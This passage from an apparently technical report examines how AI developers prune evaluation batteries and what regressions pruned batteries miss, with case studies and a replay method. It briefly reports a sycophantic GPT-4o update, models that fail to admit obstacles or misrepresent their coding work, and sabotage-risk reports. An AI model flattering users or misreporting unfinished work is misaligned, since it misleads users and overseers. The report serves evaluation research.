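OpenAI has also found some health tests more informative than others. HealthBench asks models health questions and has a language model grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. OpenAI believes HealthBench scores are approaching a noise ceiling, where imperfect grading hides any further improvement. It recommends a newer version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, partly because gains on it have better predicted gains on other evaluations. Comparing gains is a better test of redundancy than comparing scores across models, because it shows whether scores change together. OpenAI still ran the older versions "for completeness".

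| Evaluation | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench Consensus, adjusted for length | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI subtracts points for length on HealthBench because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote shorter answers than GPT-5.5, scored 2.8 points lower than GPT-5.5 without this adjustment and half a point higher with it. Changing a scoring rule between versions can therefore make a regression appear or disappear. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's results nineteen days after publishing them because it had configured the evaluation wrongly.

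In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found signs that several models had seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later found many broken tasks in it too.

#### Changes in what a developer looks for

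Developers sometimes drop a whole risk category. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under the Preparedness Framework, reasoning that the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a category for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address it than testing before release. That may be right for political influence campaigns, which depend on what many users do, but OpenAI might then discover a regression only after people had started using the model.

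An evaluation can also lose its purpose when a model crosses the threshold it was designed to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for both cyber and biological risks, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, so a test used only to rule out High capability no longer affects the decision. In a related case, Anthropic found its threshold for automated AI research increasingly hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 without subjective judgements, so it began writing reports on the risk that its models would sabotage their developers' work.

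The developers publicly attributed these decisions to saturation, poor measurement and a change in priorities. None cited cost, but it may still have influenced some of the decisions, especially when a developer had little time before a release.

When OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026, it reran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions and added the results to an appendix of its system card. This makes retiring the old versions less harmful because the next model can be compared with Astra on the same evaluations. Without such an overlap, readers can't connect the old scores to the new ones, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

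### GPT-4o: the missing sycophancy test

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

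According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Testing each change alone might therefore have missed the problem.

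Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

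The main failure was therefore that the release battery had no suitable evaluation. The testers' warning was real, but it didn't name the problem or come from an evaluation with a scoring rule. OpenAI then added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process. The behaviour was evidently measurable, since OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that August reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better.

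OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories on 15 April, nine days before the update, but keeping its persuasion tests would probably not have caught the increase in flattery. Those tests measured such things as whether a model could write convincing arguments or trick another model into making a payment, and a model can become much more flattering without getting better at either.

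### Claude in 2025: evaluations that were too insensitive

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

1. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a change to how it distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
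2. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
3. At about the same time, a change to the code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. The system sometimes left the most probable token out of consideration.

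Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations didn't pick up what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason is that only some requests were misrouted, which diluted the effect on the average score. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the average score would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. A 500-item evaluation of the kind described earlier reliably detects only falls of about 4.9 points or more, so it would often have missed the problem even in the worst hour.

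Averages also hid how many people the faults affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Someone who sends hundreds of messages has many chances to encounter a rare fault.

Anthropic's evaluations weren't sensitive enough to catch the faults, and it wasn't running them continuously on the live systems where the faults occurred. It promised to fix both problems. Running more evaluations of the same kind on each new checkpoint would have helped little, because two of the faults began on the same day in late August, without a new checkpoint.

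The third fault does involve a safeguard that Anthropic had discarded. Its engineers added a workaround for a related error in December 2024 and removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had been hiding the compiler fault. This resembles pruning because the safeguard looked redundant until a later change made it necessary, although the engineers had removed a patch rather than a test.

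### Claude Code in 2026: a test that Anthropic hadn't run

Anthropic published a second account, *An Update on Recent Claude Code Quality Reports*, in April 2026. The quality problems again had three causes, none of them a change to the model's weights, but Anthropic's evaluations failed in a different way each time.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some people had been waiting a long time for answers. Its internal evaluations had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, with much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted that trade-off, but users disliked it, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The evaluations had detected the loss in quality but had not measured how much users would mind it.

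On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had done things and repeated itself. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests. A test could have caught the bug only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it, and most benchmarks start each task afresh.

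The last cause is the most useful for judging how evaluations are selected. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its text short. The company had tested it for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

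An evaluation sensitive enough to catch the regression therefore existed, but Anthropic hadn't selected it for this change. As with CASPER's first change of instructions, the damage was hard to predict from the text of the edit. A developer might easily assume that an instruction about length wouldn't affect coding ability. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to the agent's standing instructions, which effectively ends selection for that type of change.

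A 3% drop on one evaluation in a broad set could be a false alarm, but that is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: a regression that rerun tests caught

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It also reports that they did worse on two tests, where they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user may then believe that the model completed a task it couldn't do.

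GPT-6 Astra had done very well on similar tests two months earlier. In one, OpenAI gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable and checks whether the final answer admits this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often. A developer who considered the problem solved after such large improvements, and stopped testing for it to save money, could have missed the regression in the next version, although the tests that detected that regression may not have been exactly the same as these.

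The average across the alignment tests would not have helped much either, because most results were flat and some improved. OpenAI found the regression because it kept separate tests for a narrow kind of dishonesty.

OpenAI released the models anyway, but it disclosed the problem and added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. These instructions protect people who use Codex, but a company that builds its own agent on the model would have to write similar ones.

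*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops or stop before finishing a task, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some reviewers missed its last-minute improvements. If so, the complaints may describe an earlier version. Last-minute changes also raise the question of which evaluations a developer reruns when little time is left for testing.

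### No public case of a discarded evaluation

| Regression | What happened with the evaluations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | No evaluation in the release battery; OpenAI also overruled some testers' unease |
| Claude's faulty servers, August–September 2025 | Too insensitive, and not running continuously on live systems |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | Gave a warning; Anthropic accepted the loss |
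| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | No test covered the conditions that triggered the bug |
| Claude Code's shorter text, April 2026 | One could detect it, but Anthropic didn't run it beforehand |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's omitted obstacles, November 2026 | Detected it before release; OpenAI added instructions to reduce it |

None of these cases is the kind that matters most for pruning, where a developer dropped an evaluation and a later model got worse at what it had measured. The shorter-text case comes closest, but Anthropic's account doesn't indicate that the company had ever removed the evaluation from its routine tests. As far as the public record shows, the only failure was in choosing which evaluations to run.

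This is weak evidence that pruning is harmless. Companies usually investigate after users complain, and users notice a chatty model or a forgetful coding agent much more readily than a small rise in a dangerous capability. A developer is also unlikely to find out what a dropped evaluation would have shown. Even if users report the problem, engineers may write a new test without checking whether an old one would have caught it.

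The published records aren't complete enough for outsiders to check whether a pruned battery missed later regressions. They would need a dated list of every evaluation in a company's battery, the results for each checkpoint and the reason for each removal. System cards contain only the evaluations that a company chose to report, so one that is missing from the next card may still be running internally. Some versions aren't covered. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Even a reported regression can be hard to interpret. OpenAI noted that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful image prompts and that the difference wasn't statistically significant. A reader would need the number of prompts to work out how large a decline the test could have missed.

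Someone would have to rerun a retired evaluation on later models to confirm a case of harmful pruning. Outsiders can do this with SWE-bench Verified because its tasks are public, although its flawed tests would make the result hard to trust. For "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", only OpenAI has both the tests and the old results.

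## Measuring how many regressions a pruned battery misses

A developer that has kept full results for a series of past checkpoints can test pruning by replay. It prunes the battery using only the results it had at an early checkpoint, then checks which later regressions the smaller battery would have missed. Most of this requires no new model runs. Shi and colleagues did much the same with old software builds when they measured failed-build detection loss.

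### The replay, step by step

Suppose a developer has 40 evaluations and full results for 15 checkpoints.

1. It applies its pruning rule to the results for checkpoints 1 to 5. Everything the rule depends on, including correlations, item difficulties and the choice of the rule itself, has to come from those five checkpoints.
2. For checkpoint 6, it gives the selection rule what a real selector would have had, such as a description of the new training data, the budget and the earlier results. The rule picks the evaluations to run.
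3. It looks up the results of those evaluations and applies a fixed alarm rule, such as a significant fall on a paired test.
4. It repeats this for checkpoints 7 to 15, hiding the results of every evaluation that the pruning rule removed or the selection rule skipped.
5. It compares the alarms with a separate list of confirmed regressions.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the archive contains every result, while a selector using a pruned battery would have had gaps in its records. Filling those gaps from the archive would understate the harm from pruning.

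The developer should prune once and only select after that. In the experiment on C programs, Ruland and Lochau reduced each suite again just before measuring it, which made the effect of earlier pruning harder to isolate. The developer should also repeat the replay with other cut-offs, since pruning after checkpoint 5 might work unusually well or badly by chance.

A replay can't show how missing a regression would have changed later checkpoints. If the developer had missed one at checkpoint 6, it might have trained checkpoint 7 from the damaged model, and the archive doesn't contain that version of checkpoint 7.

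### Four arms and a random control

The developer runs the replay in four ways, or arms: with the full battery, with selection only, with reduction only, and with both. It needs all four because reduction can lower detection without harming selection. A pruned battery has fewer tests, so a selector will usually find fewer regressions with it even if it chooses equally well. Reduction harms selection only if selecting tests lowers detection more in the pruned battery than in the full one.

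If D is the number of confirmed regressions that an arm finds, the interaction is

(D_both − D_reduction) − (D_selection − D_full).

The first bracket is the change from selecting within the pruned battery, and the second is the change from selecting within the full battery. A negative result means selection caused a larger loss after pruning.

A checkpoint trained most recently on medical data might start refusing harmless questions and score lower on both a medical test and a legal test. If the pruning rule had already removed the medical test as a duplicate of the legal one, a developer that runs the whole pruned battery would still catch the problem, because that battery includes the legal test. A developer that selects tests from the full battery based on the latest training data would also catch it, because the selection rule would pick the medical test. But a developer that selects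 from the pruned battery would miss it, because the medical test is gone and the rule would not pick the legal test based on medical training data.

Proportions can give a different answer from differences. Suppose the full battery finds 20 regressions, selection alone finds 10, reduction alone finds 10, and both together find 5. Measured by differences, the interaction is +5, as if pruning had helped selection. But selection halves the number of regressions found whether or not the battery is reduced, so proportions show no interaction. Proportions seem more natural here, because a battery that can find fewer regressions can also miss fewer through selection. The developer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

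The selector's budget also affects the comparison. If the selector always runs eight evaluations, the comparison is a fair test of selection, but pruning doesn't reduce testing. If it runs a fifth of the available evaluations, it runs eight from a battery of 40 but only three from a battery of 15, so part of the loss comes from running fewer evaluations. A developer that wants to isolate the harm to selection should keep the number of evaluations run the same or, better, their total cost.

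Any smaller battery tends to find fewer regressions, so the replay also needs to compare the pruned battery with random ones that cost as much to run. The developer can try a thousand random batteries without rerunning any evaluations because the results are already in the archive. If the pruned battery finds no more regressions than they do, the pruning rule is no better than choosing evaluations at random.

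In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) compared several ways of choosing small sets of benchmark questions, using results from hundreds of models. They looked for the smallest gap in full scores at which a small set would order two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ordering closer models often took 250 questions, and at that size random sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods. Models of the same size were especially hard to separate: with 25 MMLU-Pro questions, 51% of comparisons among models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable. Successive checkpoints are likely to be at least as close in score.

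### What counts as a true regression

Some of the full battery's alarms are false, so counting the alarms that the smaller arms miss can overstate their detection loss. If the model never changes over ten checkpoints, 40 evaluations give 400 comparisons, and a two-sided test at the 5% level will show about ten significant falls by chance. A battery pruned to ten evaluations would include only a quarter of those falls on average, so its detection loss would come out at about 75% even though the model never regressed.

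The developer therefore needs a second, stronger test to decide which regressions are real. Before the replay, it can split each evaluation's items in half, much as Yauney and colleagues split each benchmark to check their subsets on new questions. The replay uses one half. The developer runs the old and new checkpoints again on the other half, several times per item, and confirms a regression if the score has clearly fallen, or risen for a dangerous capability, by more than a chosen amount, such as 3 points.

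The developer also has to run this confirmation on evaluations that raised no alarm, or at least on a random sample of them. If the developer checked only the full battery's alarms, the full battery would automatically find 100% of the confirmed regressions. Some cases will remain unresolved because the confidence interval includes the 3-point threshold, and the developer should report those separately.

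Holding back items makes the replay less sensitive. If 15% of items change result, a 500-item evaluation can reliably detect a fall of about 4.9 points or more, but half of those items can reliably detect only a fall of about 6.9 points or more. A developer that can write new items for the confirmation avoids this loss.

Fresh runs should also use a different machine where possible. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 stored answers six times each. The answers came from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In 23 cases the stored verdict disagreed with all six new ones, and seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Repeating a test six times on one machine therefore didn't rule out an effect of that machine. The disagreements were a small share of the total, though, and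 only the grading could vary because the answers were fixed.

Some real declines last for only one checkpoint. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The lowest-scoring checkpoint may really answer slightly worse, so a test with enough items could confirm its decline. Users would experience the decline if the developer released that checkpoint, but during training it would usually disappear by the next checkpoint. A replay meant to assess releases should count these declines, but one meant to assess monitoring during training probably shouldn't.

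The developer also has to decide whether drops on three maths evaluations count as one regression or three. If it counts one per evaluation, the pruned battery by definition misses every regression on the removed evaluations, and the replay mostly measures how much the developer removed. If any alarm counts as finding everything wrong with a checkpoint, an alarm for maths would also count as finding a change in refusals that the battery missed. Shi and colleagues had the same problem matching test failures to faults, and reported the loss under several assumptions. A reasonable compromise is to group the evaluations by what they measure, before looking at the results, and count at most one regression per group at each checkpoint.

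### Planting regressions on purpose

A developer may have only a few confirmed regressions on record. Software researchers plant bugs when they have too few real ones, and an AI developer can similarly damage a model on purpose. Ruland and Lochau compared each faulty program with a correct copy of the same revision. An AI developer can similarly train two copies of a model from one checkpoint, identically except for the damage. Any difference between them beyond ordinary training and testing noise comes from the damage.

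Fine-tuning on harmful examples is the most flexible method, because the developer can vary how many are mixed into ordinary training data. Fine-tuning on Kaplan's subtly harmful medical advice caused a regression that appeared mainly with reasoning off, the kind that a pruned battery could miss. Data that isn't malicious can also cause regressions. *ReCatcher* (2025), which tests code-writing models after fine-tuning, merging and new releases, reports that the choice of fine-tuning data can introduce syntax errors.

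In its simplest form, heavy compression needs no training data, but its effects are uneven. In a pilot described in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a compressed model scored significantly lower on 400 MMLU questions, by 4.25 points. Two comparisons on 200 GSM8K problems showed no significant change. Detecting one would have taken 4,923 problems in one comparison and 17,347 in the other, but GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. Planted regressions therefore need confirmation too, because the developer knows how it compressed the model but not which abilities suffered.

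Leaving out training data takes the most compute, though some of the models already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 small models on 25 data mixtures. Four of the mixtures are a standard collection with something removed: code, both maths and code, Reddit posts, or Flan (a set of instruction examples). A model trained without code has a known gap compared with one trained on the whole collection. But each model was trained separately from scratch, which is a much bigger change than an update. Scores for the same mixture could also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points when only the random seed changed, so a small difference in scores between mixtures may be chance.

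The easiest method is to damage the model's answers without changing the model. For example, the developer can add extra brackets to programs so that an interpreter can't parse them. Execution tests will catch this, because a program that doesn't parse can't run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), none of 70,239 invalid programs received any credit from such tests. A language model judge that only reads the code may miss the extra brackets, so a developer that had pruned its execution tests as duplicates of that judge could miss the damage. Such edits can show whether an evaluation detects a given fault, but not how often training produces it.

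A weakness of all planted regressions is that the experimenter chooses their size and kind, while real ones are often small side effects of training meant to improve the model. If the damage is so severe that every evaluation detects it, pruning will look harmless. It helps to vary the dose, for example by making 1%, 5% and 25% of the training data harmful. The selection rule should use only an ordinary description of the data, such as "medical advice", because a label that mentioned harm would make it too easy to choose the right evaluations.

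The software results suggest that tests with planted faults may also underestimate the share of regressions a pruned battery misses. In the Java projects, the reduced suites missed a much larger share of real failed builds than of planted bugs. A developer should therefore use planted regressions to get enough cases, and check the result against any real regressions it has.

### An example with 20 regressions

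Suppose the confirmed list contains 20 regressions. All the arms use the same alarm threshold for each evaluation, so a smaller arm finds only regressions that the full battery also finds. These numbers are invented:

| Battery | Found by running all of it | Found by running a selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 | 16 |
| Pruned | 13 | 10 |
| Random, same cost (average) | 11 | 9 |

Detection loss is the share of the 18 regressions found by the full battery that an arm misses. It is 11% (2/18) for selection only, 28% (5/18) for reduction only, and 44% (8/18) for both. This measure leaves out the two regressions that the full battery missed, so the developer should report those as well.

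Selection loses two regressions in the full battery and three in the pruned one, so the interaction is (10 − 13) − (16 − 18) = −1. Selection keeps 89% of the regressions the full battery can find (16 of 18) and 77% of those the pruned battery can find (10 of 13).

Selection alone misses two of the 18 regressions, and reduction alone misses five. Even if those are seven different regressions, each method finds the other 11 by itself. Using both methods together finds only ten, so combining them misses at least one regression that either would find alone, like the refusals in the medical and legal tests.

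The pruned battery finds more regressions than the random ones, so the past results helped the developer choose which evaluations to keep. Selecting from a random battery loses two regressions, the same number as selecting from the full battery. Taken at face value, this would mean that the extra loss came from which evaluations the pruning rule removed, not just how many.

But 20 cases are far too few to rely on that. The 95% confidence intervals for detection loss are:

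| Arm | Detection loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 11% | 1% to 35% |
| Reduction only | 28% | 10% to 53% |
| Both | 44% | 22% to 69% |

A developer could conclude that using both methods loses a substantial share of regressions, but could not tell whether that share is a quarter or two thirds. The interaction is much less certain, because only one of the 18 regressions shows it. That case proves that this kind of loss can happen, but the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 27%. If the true rate were one in 18, and the combination never found anything that either method alone had missed, the full battery would need to find about 140 regressions for the developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant interaction.

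Even this estimate assumes the regressions are independent. If all 20 come from four bad checkpoints, they provide evidence closer to four cases than to 20, and the intervals should be wider. Repeating the replay with other cut-offs doesn't solve this, since it reuses the same regressions. Planting regressions is probably the only practical way for most developers to reach 140, and the planted regressions should come from many kinds of damage.

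### Studies that have done part of this

No published study appears to have run all four arms on successive checkpoints of an AI model, though a developer may have done so privately. In their survey, Ling and colleagues list generalisation to newer models as an open problem and recommend testing shortened benchmarks on new releases, but they don't describe any replay that counts missed regressions.

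*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) is the closest study in method. Huang took finished results for pairs of AI agents and replayed them as if the evaluator had stopped partway. For each pair, Huang checked whether the partial results supported the same conclusion as the whole benchmark about whether one agent led the other by more than a given margin. The evaluator could also leave the comparison undecided.

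Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if it met three conditions. The evaluator reached the wrong conclusion in at most 5% of cases in each direction, rarely decided before covering all the main groups of tasks, and left at most 25% of comparisons undecided. The smallest sufficient shares were:

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Lead over 5 points | Lead over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
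| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

The high figures for SWE-bench come mainly from undecided comparisons. Using a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the evaluator was rarely wrong but reached no conclusion for 94% of comparisons. A replay of regressions should also report inconclusive results separately, because "no alarm" can mean either that the model has not regressed or that the developer ran too few items to know.

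Huang also tested running the cheapest tasks first on tau-bench. A quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but the evaluator never covered all three subject areas properly. It wrongly rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where that agent led by more than 5 points. With only six pairs of agents, the error rate is uncertain, but a developer that prunes by cost alone runs the same kind of risk.

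These results don't answer the question about pruning and selection. Huang compared different agents on public leaderboards, not successive versions of one agent. The replay didn't remove tasks based on earlier versions or choose them according to what had changed. It also treated the finished benchmark as the truth, so a lead of one task counted as real in the "any lead" column even though another run might reverse it.

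Other studies cover parts of this design. Muse and colleagues ran something like the selection-only arm when they compared CASPER with a random order, but without an earlier pruning step. Zeng and Papailiopoulos followed chronological order by predicting 27 models' scores from earlier models, but measured errors in the scores rather than missed regressions.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) measures how much scores vary from one training step to the next. Its method chooses items to suit the model's current ability. On the smallest subsets, the variation was 10.7 with this method and 29.0 with random items. Lower variation makes a real drop easier to notice, but a method that smoothed away real drops would also produce low variation, so this result doesn't prove that the method catches regressions.

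### Public data for a replay

Researchers outside the big companies could run at least a small replay on capabilities:

| Source | What it contains | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Heineman and colleagues | Results on 30 benchmarks, including the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models and 3,200 checkpoints from 20 smaller runs | No safety evaluations |
| Magnusson and colleagues | More than 30,000 checkpoints, with results on ten multiple-choice benchmarks | Small models in separate training runs |
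| Darwin Gödel Machine archive | 6,006 results for 245 versions of a coding agent | One benchmark, and few versions with full results |

The data from Heineman and colleagues are the best starting point. The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, range from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the benchmarks cover knowledge, maths and code. A researcher could prune the battery using the earlier checkpoints in a series, then test the pruned battery on the later ones. However, the last checkpoints of a training run are very similar, so there may be few real regressions to find. The 20 smaller runs, which differ only in their random starting weights or data order, would at least help estimate how many false alarms to expect.

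The same dataset also includes results for Magnusson and colleagues' 25 data mixtures. These results are useful because their own ten benchmarks include no programming tests, so they are poor at detecting the effect of removing code. However, the models have at most about a billion parameters and may score too low on programming tests to show the difference.

Unlike the others, the Darwin Gödel Machine archive contains versions that differ from their parents by changes to the agent's code, which a selector could inspect. But only eight versions of the full system attempted nearly all of the 200 tasks, and because the tasks come from a single benchmark, the archive can be used to test the pruning of items but not of whole evaluations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix covers 133 benchmarks, but 77% of its scores are missing.

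The Allen Institute has also made a real pruning decision that researchers could replay. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers measured how noisy each benchmark was, using the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and ten outside models. They removed some benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between favouring yes and favouring no. They kept CruxEval, which asks models to predict a program's inputs and outputs, but left it out of the average because it was noisy. They also replaced 1,000-item samples with full benchmarks where they could, so they pruned partly to get more reliable results from the remaining benchmarks. Running BoolQ on later Olmo checkpoints would show whether removing it hid any regression, although its noise would make all but a large one hard to confirm.

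No comparable public series appears to exist for safety evaluations. EleutherAI has released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and anyone could run safety tests on them, but the models are small and the checkpoints come from the main phase of training. Refusals, honesty under pressure and similar behaviour depend heavily on later phases, when developers train a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. To study those phases, a researcher would have to produce both the checkpoints and the test results, or persuade a developer to run the analysis on those it already has.

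## Keeping pruned evaluations available

If a developer's replay shows that pruning misses regressions, the developer can keep the pruned evaluations in working order and run them less often, rather than go back to running every evaluation on every checkpoint.

### Deleting and skipping

Skipping an evaluation saves as much on the next checkpoint as deleting it, but the developer can still run a skipped evaluation later. For example, a developer that has skipped its test of harmless requests can run it when an update involves refusals.

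A developer that keeps a pruned evaluation and its saved models can also find which update caused a regression. Suppose a full run at checkpoint 20 shows that the evaluation's score has fallen since the last full run, at checkpoint 10. The developer can test checkpoint 15, then a checkpoint near the middle of whichever half contains the fall, and so on. It will find the responsible update in at most four runs, provided that the fall was lasting and large enough to show in a single run. A developer that had deleted the evaluation would probably never learn of the regression.

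In the C experiment in *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies*, carrying forward the reduced suite instead of the full one clearly hurt detection only when Ruland and Lochau combined exact minimisation with revealing tests. A likely reason is that exact minimisation leaves no spare tests to make up for those it removes. If so, keeping pruned evaluations available matters most to developers that prune hardest, but the evidence is weak because of the experiment's final round of reduction.

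### A core, a rotation and full runs

A developer could run a core of evaluations and a random selection of the others on every checkpoint, and run the full battery before each release and after any large change in training. If the battery has 40 evaluations that take equal compute, with 10 in the core and a 20% chance of running each of the other 30, each checkpoint gets an average of 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 evaluations, which take 40% of the compute of the full battery. A lasting regression that shows up in only one evaluation outside the core has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of going untested for five checkpoints.

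The developer can shorten the wait at no extra cost by dividing the 30 evaluations into five groups of six and running one group per checkpoint. It can repeat the groups in a fixed order or reshuffle all 30 after each round:

| Schedule | Average wait for a test | Untested after five checkpoints | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 20% chances | 5 checkpoints | 33% | No limit |
| Fixed cycle | 3 checkpoints | 0% | 5 checkpoints |
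| Reshuffled cycle | 3.4 checkpoints | 16% | 9 checkpoints |

The reshuffled cycle seems the better compromise. The fixed cycle looks best here, but it can line up with the training schedule. If the developer adds new safety data at every fifth checkpoint, the same six evaluations will always follow that change. Staff who know which tests come next may also tune the model towards them. Choosing at random is also reasonable because Sheng and Lu found that no single signal reliably predicts what an update will damage.

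Adding a full run at every tenth checkpoint would raise the average compute per checkpoint from 40% to 46% of a full run, and no pruned evaluation would wait more than ten checkpoints to be run again. Running the full battery only before a release would take less compute, but the developer would then find regressions from many updates at once, with little time to separate or fix them.

A test can also miss a regression when it runs. If each run detects the regression 80% of the time, the chance that it remains undetected after five checkpoints, with a separate 20% draw at each, rises from 33% to 42%. But if the same regression affects three rotated evaluations, the chance that none of them runs in five checkpoints is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. This is a good reason to keep near-duplicates in the rotation instead of deleting them.

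Evaluations differ in cost, so the developer shouldn't give them all the same chance of running at each checkpoint. Let wᵢ be the expected harm per checkpoint from an undetected regression in evaluation i, let cᵢ be the cost of running it, and let pᵢ be its chance of running at each checkpoint. The average wait until it runs is 1/pᵢ checkpoints. Minimising the total expected harm, Σwᵢ/pᵢ, for a fixed budget Σcᵢpᵢ makes pᵢ proportional to √(wᵢ/cᵢ). An agentic evaluation that costs nine times as much as a question-and-answer test should therefore run a third as often, if the expected harm is the same.

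Random runs also let the developer estimate how many regressions it is missing. Suppose it runs each rotated evaluation on both the new checkpoint and the previous one, and confirms three new regressions over 20 checkpoints. Since it ran a fifth of the possible tests, running all of them would have found about 15. With only three cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 44, but the estimate improves as results accumulate. Testing the previous checkpoint as well raises the number of evaluation runs per checkpoint from 16 to 22.

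The core should contain sensitive tests that need few resources to run, and these can include tests that models already pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that evaluations with high pass rates "graduate" into a regression suite that runs continuously. These evaluations no longer measure progress, but a drop in their scores shows that something has broken. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, keeps separate suites for measuring quality and for catching regressions. Moving saturated tests to a regression suite is better than removing them, at least when they need few resources to run.

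Some teams run small tests even more often. *GardenBench* (2026) is a lightweight daily evaluation for models that providers may change after release. Anthropic advises teams that use its coding agent to run their evaluation suite on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration. After each incident in live use, the team responsible also writes an evaluation for it, which stays in the suite.

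Even a full run covers only the evaluations in the battery and the version of the product tested. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public ones when the product's quality fell that spring. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public builds and to introduce changes gradually, which limits how many people a missed regression can reach.

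### What a correlation shouldn't remove

A high correlation isn't enough reason to delete an evaluation that measures a severe or rare harm, that every model scores zero on, or that a published framework requires.

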